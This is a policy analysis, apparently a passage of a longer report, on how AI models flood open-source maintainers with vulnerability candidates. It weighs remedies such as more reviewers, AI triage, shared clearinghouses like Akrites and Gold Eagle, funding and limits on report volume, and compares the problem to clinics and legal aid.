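A recipient can judge one intermediary by its first ten items, but Anthropic's models alone produce more than 600 candidates a week. The average weekly flow at each stage is calculated from the change between the totals Anthropic published on 22 May 2026 and its totals for 2 November.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
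| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 191 |
| Confirmed | 1,726 | 6,009 | 183 |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | 60 |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 | 89 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 23 |

For every flaw that maintainers patched, Anthropic sent six or seven reports and its models produced 28 candidates.

These rates are rough because the counting rules changed. The May totals covered only Claude Mythos Preview, while the November totals include other Claude models, so some of the added candidates may have been found before May. Anthropic has also stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings, which makes the rise in reports look smaller. Anthropic probably also misses some patches, since maintainers don't always announce them.

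Patches also lag behind reports, and a maintainer could hardly have fixed a flaw that arrived in late October. But the delay does not explain the whole gap. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws that maintainers had heard about by 22 May, they would have fixed only 39% of those flaws after more than five months. (The true ceiling is somewhat higher, because some of the 1,596 were duplicates.)

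### Why more reviewing can mean fewer repairs

Anthropic calls human triage and review "the rate limiting step". However, since May the outside firms have confirmed about 183 findings a week, while only 60 a week have gone to maintainers. The number of findings confirmed but not reported has grown from 1,259 to 4,147. Some of these, such as duplicates, will never be reported, but a second queue has clearly formed between review and reporting.

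Maintainers have a third queue, of flaws reported to them but not yet patched, which grew from 1,499 in May to 4,458 in November. At 23 patches a week, clearing it would take almost four years, even if Anthropic sent nothing more. If the firms doubled their output and Anthropic reported every flaw they confirmed, maintainers would receive about 455 reports a week, three times as many as now.

More reports can reduce the number of repairs. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week, and each real flaw takes three hours to assess and five to repair. With five reports a week, the team can fix all five. With ten, assessment takes 30 hours and leaves time for only two repairs. With 13, assessment takes 39 hours and leaves too little time for a single repair.

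Repairing a flaw can move the queue again, this time to users, who still have to install the new version. Luta Security cites Verizon's finding that in 31% of breaches in 2025, attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw, usually one that already had a patch. A high patch count alone therefore doesn't show that users are safer.

### Hiring more intermediaries

More reviewers would at least stop the backlog of unreviewed candidates from growing. Apart from the candidates that Anthropic reports directly, about 549 a week need a review, nearly three times as many as the firms have managed. At three hours each, those reviews would take about 41 full-time people. Clearing the 28,365 candidates that nobody has reviewed or reported would take another 45 person-years.

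An AI company could afford to have the backlog checked. Contrast Security's estimate of checking costs works out at about $72 an hour, so the whole backlog would cost roughly $6 million. Specialist firms probably charge considerably more, but finding enough skilled people may be harder than paying them. A reviewer has to understand memory errors or encryption and learn how each project works. The people who know a project best are often its maintainers, and hiring them as reviewers would take them away from repairs.

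Hiring therefore helps most if intermediaries also write fixes. In 1,600 hours, a team could review 533 candidates, or it could review 200 and draft a repair for each. The second option would probably lead to more repairs, even though it would look worse on a dashboard. Teams can easily find issues faster than they fix them. In November, two-thirds of Patch the Planet's issues were still waiting for a patch.

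### AI triage with people on the hard cases

AI can check candidates much faster than people can. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes how MDASH, the scanner from the GitHub pilot, does this with more than 100 specialised AI agents running on several models. Some agents read the code and propose flaws. Others, called debaters, argue over whether an attacker could reach and exploit each one. The system then merges findings that describe the same flaw and, where it can, builds and runs an input that triggers the flaw.

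Microsoft tested the system on a private practice driver with 21 planted flaws, and it found all 21 with no false alarms. In old versions of two Windows components, it found 96% of the 28 flaws Microsoft had confirmed in one over five years, and all seven in the other. It also reproduced 88.45% of the 1,507 known flaws in CyberGym, a public benchmark.

These are good results, but they are better evidence about finding flaws than about triage. Every CyberGym task contains a real flaw, and the system receives a description of it, so the score can't show how often the system would accept a false report. The tests on old Windows code measured only how many known flaws the system found, and the models may have learned about some of them in training. Microsoft never published the practice driver, so the test on it avoids that problem, and it also checks for false alarms. But that test was one run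 on one program, and planted flaws may be easier to recognise than real ones.

The 96% also depended on human expertise. In that Windows component, which manages log files, many findings looked plausible until someone tried to build a log file that would trigger them. Microsoft's engineers wrote a plug-in that can build such files. A volunteer project would need someone with similar knowledge to write its own.

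All of these are Microsoft's own tests. Evidence from recipients is mixed. The curl team upheld only one of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos marked "confirmed". Anthropic reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems with Mythos and considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. These results may not conflict, because Cloudflare counted bugs and curl counted vulnerabilities. A better test would give AI and human reviewers the same mix of real and false reports and compare their decisions with the recipients' verdicts.

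Until such results exist, people can check the doubtful cases and a sample of the rest. Suppose an AI system sorts 1,000 candidate flaws into 500 to accept, 400 to reject and 100 it cannot settle. Reviewers check all 100 doubtful ones, plus 60 accepted and 60 rejected ones chosen at random, which makes 220 reviews instead of 1,000. If three of the 60 rejects turn out to be real flaws, the 400 rejects probably include about 20 real flaws, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 55. The intermediary then knows that the system is rejecting real flaws, but has recovered only three of them.

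Adding a second AI checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. If each of two checkers wrongly passes 10% of false findings and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If both make the same mistakes because neither has the project's threat model, 10% still get past. MDASH uses a separate model to challenge the main one, but a different model can't supply information that only the maintainers have. Microsoft also kept human reviewers for the GitHub pilot.

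### Pooling the work

Removing duplicates properly requires a desk that receives everyone's reports, as the CyberTipline does for abuse images. The Linux Foundation's Akrites aims to be such a desk for critical open-source software. Its technology chief, Christopher Robinson, said in August that it had received thousands of reports and that an estimated 30% were duplicates (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*). If Akrites could remove all the duplicates with little effort, its reviewers could check 43% more distinct flaws in the same hours.

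Akrites has more than 20 founding members, including JPMorganChase and Vodafone as well as the AI companies. Each pays a fee and lends one to ten engineers, for a total of between 20 and 200 or more. Keeping up with Anthropic's candidates alone would take 41 people. Akrites could therefore make a real difference if most members lend several engineers full time, but very little if each lends only one.

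The engineers are supposed to take in reports, remove duplicates, check what remains, prepare repairs and coordinate publication. The Linux Foundation says Akrites will also act as "maintainer of last resort" and release the fix itself if a critical package has no active maintainer. This could help with abandoned software, which has nobody to act on even a perfect report.

The plan met with suspicion on the oss-security list. *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (Perez, 2026) quotes a message in which Eli Schwartz argued that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the ones putting users at risk. Schwartz had heard that Akrites would declare itself the maintainer of last resort whenever a project didn't fix its software "fast enough", and that members could pay their dues in AI computing credits.

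Wheeler (2026), who works at the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied in the same thread that the last resort applies only when there is no active maintainer. This answers the objection as Schwartz put it, but the announcement does not define "active". libexpat and curl temporarily stopped accepting vulnerability reports in the summer, and a clear definition would reassure projects that they can take a planned break without risking a takeover. Wheeler did not respond to the point about credits. Credits could pay for removing duplicates or drafting patches, but a maintainer still has to review the result.

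Another participant, Albert Veli, worried that Akrites would duplicate the private list through which Linux distributions receive early notice of fixes. Alan Coopersmith answered that projects use that list only after they have verified and fixed a flaw. Perron (2026), the director of Akrites' response team, agreed and promised to use existing channels. Perron wrote that the team would, by default, validate each finding, remove duplicates and have a patch ready before any disclosure. If it does, maintainers should receive fewer reports, with more of the work already done. Perron also wants to involve maintainers early in developing the fixes, which should improve the patches but will take some of their time.

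In August, Robinson expected the platform to start taking automated reports in September. There is no clear public confirmation that it did, and no published count of flaws that Akrites has helped to fix.

The US government's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is further along. An executive order of 2 June told the Treasury and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to set it up, and the White House announced it in July. At that point the administration had not said who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, and it could coordinate repairs but not order them (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). By mid-August CISA and the Treasury had launched the software. It takes in reports, helps validate them, checks for duplicates and opens cases in VINCE, CISA's existing coordination platform, according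 to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026).

Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown, though the programme might help organisations decide what to patch first. Luta Security says a clearinghouse without the internal processes to handle what it receives is like "an organism without a digestive system". Staffing is a concern because CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce (Bhakta, 2026, *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*). Neither Gold Eagle nor Akrites has public results showing whether maintainers now receive fewer duplicates or fix more flaws.

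Pooling also works less well when there are several pools. Poireault counted at least five industry projects and coalitions, Akrites among them, that had appeared within a few months. They have different aims. IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, for example, concentrates on Red Hat's enterprise customers. But if two people report the same flaw to different coalitions, neither coalition will recognise the duplicate unless the coalitions share reports. Akrites is building its platform on VINCE, which should make sharing with CISA technically easier. Any shared store of unfixed flaws would also be very valuable to attackers, and Akrites planned a security audit and a test attack before opening.

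### Giving recipients the tools and money

Some maintainers would rather do without the outsiders. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that projects used to owe security researchers a prompt response because the researchers offered rare insight and kept it secret until a fix was ready. AI has made that insight common, since maintainers and attackers can run the models themselves. The scarce work is now deciding which findings are real. Valsorda, who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, thinks outsiders can't meaningfully help with this unless the maintainers already trust them, because reading reports from untrusted outsiders is no better than reading a model's raw output.

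The argument is strong against people who forward a model's output but weaker against an intermediary who sends a failing test, because a maintainer can run the test without trusting its author. Trust can also grow quickly when an intermediary begins by asking what the project needs. Valsorda's alternative assumes that maintainers have access to good models and time to go through the results, but libexpat's maintainer, for one, had little time.

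Organisations with staff can fix many vulnerabilities when they scan their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single Firefox release while testing Mythos. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning tool that can also propose repairs, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. That is about 700 a week, compared with 23 a week in Anthropic's open-source programme. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. It did not say how many companies were involved or how serious the flaws were, so the 30-to-one ratio is only suggestive. Still, it fits the other evidence that paid repair time matters more than another layer of checking.

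The money so far is small for the number of projects. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI have given $12.5 million for open-source security, according to ITOps Times. Split equally among the 680 projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws, that would be about $18,400 each, which buys five hours of work a week for a year at $72 an hour. A maintainer with three spare hours a week would have nearly triple the time, but the organisers hope to reach hundreds of thousands of projects. The kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman supports the effort but says that funding alone won't solve the problem.

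A grant also can't create a new maintainer quickly, and someone has to keep paying after it ends. The City of Munich, for example, agreed to fund libexpat for up to six months. After the PHP flaws in October, OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) urged policymakers to provide sustained investment. Retainers are one way to sustain funding. Valsorda belongs to Geomys, a group of professional Go maintainers whose clients pay for continuing maintenance and direct access to their expertise. That arrangement suits software that companies know they depend on, but it does less for a small library that they use without noticing.

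### Limits on what sources send

A source can reduce the load faster than anyone else by sending fewer reports. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy already commits the company to matching its pace to what maintainers can absorb, and the company considers severity and a maintainer's existing workload when deciding whom to contact. It has averaged 149 reports a week since May, down from roughly 186 a week in the first 60 days. The new counting rules may explain some of that fall, and the backlog of unpatched reports has kept growing.

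Sending only serious flaws would help, but probably not enough. Anthropic estimates that about a third of the flaws it had reported by May were high or critical in severity. If the proportion is the same today, that would be about 50 reports a week, still more than twice the number of patches.

A ceiling on open reports would adjust to each project's speed. For example, a project that fixes two flaws a week might allow six open reports. A source would send a new report only when the project closed an old one, so no report would wait much longer than three weeks. But if five sources each applied their own ceiling of six, the project could have 30 open at once. The sources would have to share one ceiling, which a body such as Akrites could manage, with the usual exemption for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

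While a source withholds a flaw, somebody else may find it. Garrity expects other researchers to rediscover many of Anthropic's findings before the company reports them, and worries that attackers will too. Valsorda notes that attackers probably have the same trouble sorting real flaws from false ones. That is somewhat reassuring, but an attacker can stop after finding one useful flaw, while the maintainers have to deal with all of them. A limit is therefore easier to justify for minor bugs than for serious flaws, and only if the source uses the extra time to prepare better tests and fixes. It also can't restrain people who don't agree to it.

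### What would work in clinics and legal aid

Outside software, AI triage loses its strongest check, which is reproducing the problem. MDASH can run an input to test whether a program fails, but nobody can rerun a clinic visit or a tenant's phone call. Two models could still debate whether a transcript supports a note, but they can't check anything the transcript leaves out. In legal aid, AI can move a caller with a court date to the front of the queue, but people still need to review most refusals.

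Clinics would save almost no work by removing duplicates, the main benefit of pooling, because every visit produces a different note. Sharing records would also expose patients' private information. Clinics could instead share what they learn about the software. If one finds that a product often records rejected treatments as given, it could warn the others without naming any patients. They could also share a set of staged visits for testing each new version. Legal aid offices could do the same with invented intake interviews. A joint intake desk is riskier for them because its staff might hear confidential facts from both parents in a custody dispute, creating a conflict of interest for the offices it serves.

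Clinics have less need to limit how many notes AI drafts, because the number of visits already limits it. Their difficulty is that the total cost of checking notes rises in step with the number of patients. A clinic could pay for a few extra minutes between appointments so that clinicians can check their own notes, instead of hiring scribes to compare drafts with transcripts. No trial has compared the two approaches.

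A software company can slow the flow of vulnerability reports because some can wait until August, but a legal aid office can't put off a tenant with a hearing on Thursday. Adding intake capacity also runs into the same limit as adding vulnerability reviewers. Suppose an office finds 30 eligible people a week and its lawyers can take ten. If AI doubles the number of eligible people to 60, the lawyers can still take only ten, and each applicant's chance falls from one in three to one in six. The office may choose the ten more wisely, which matters a great deal to someone about to lose their home, but it needs more lawyers to help more than ten.
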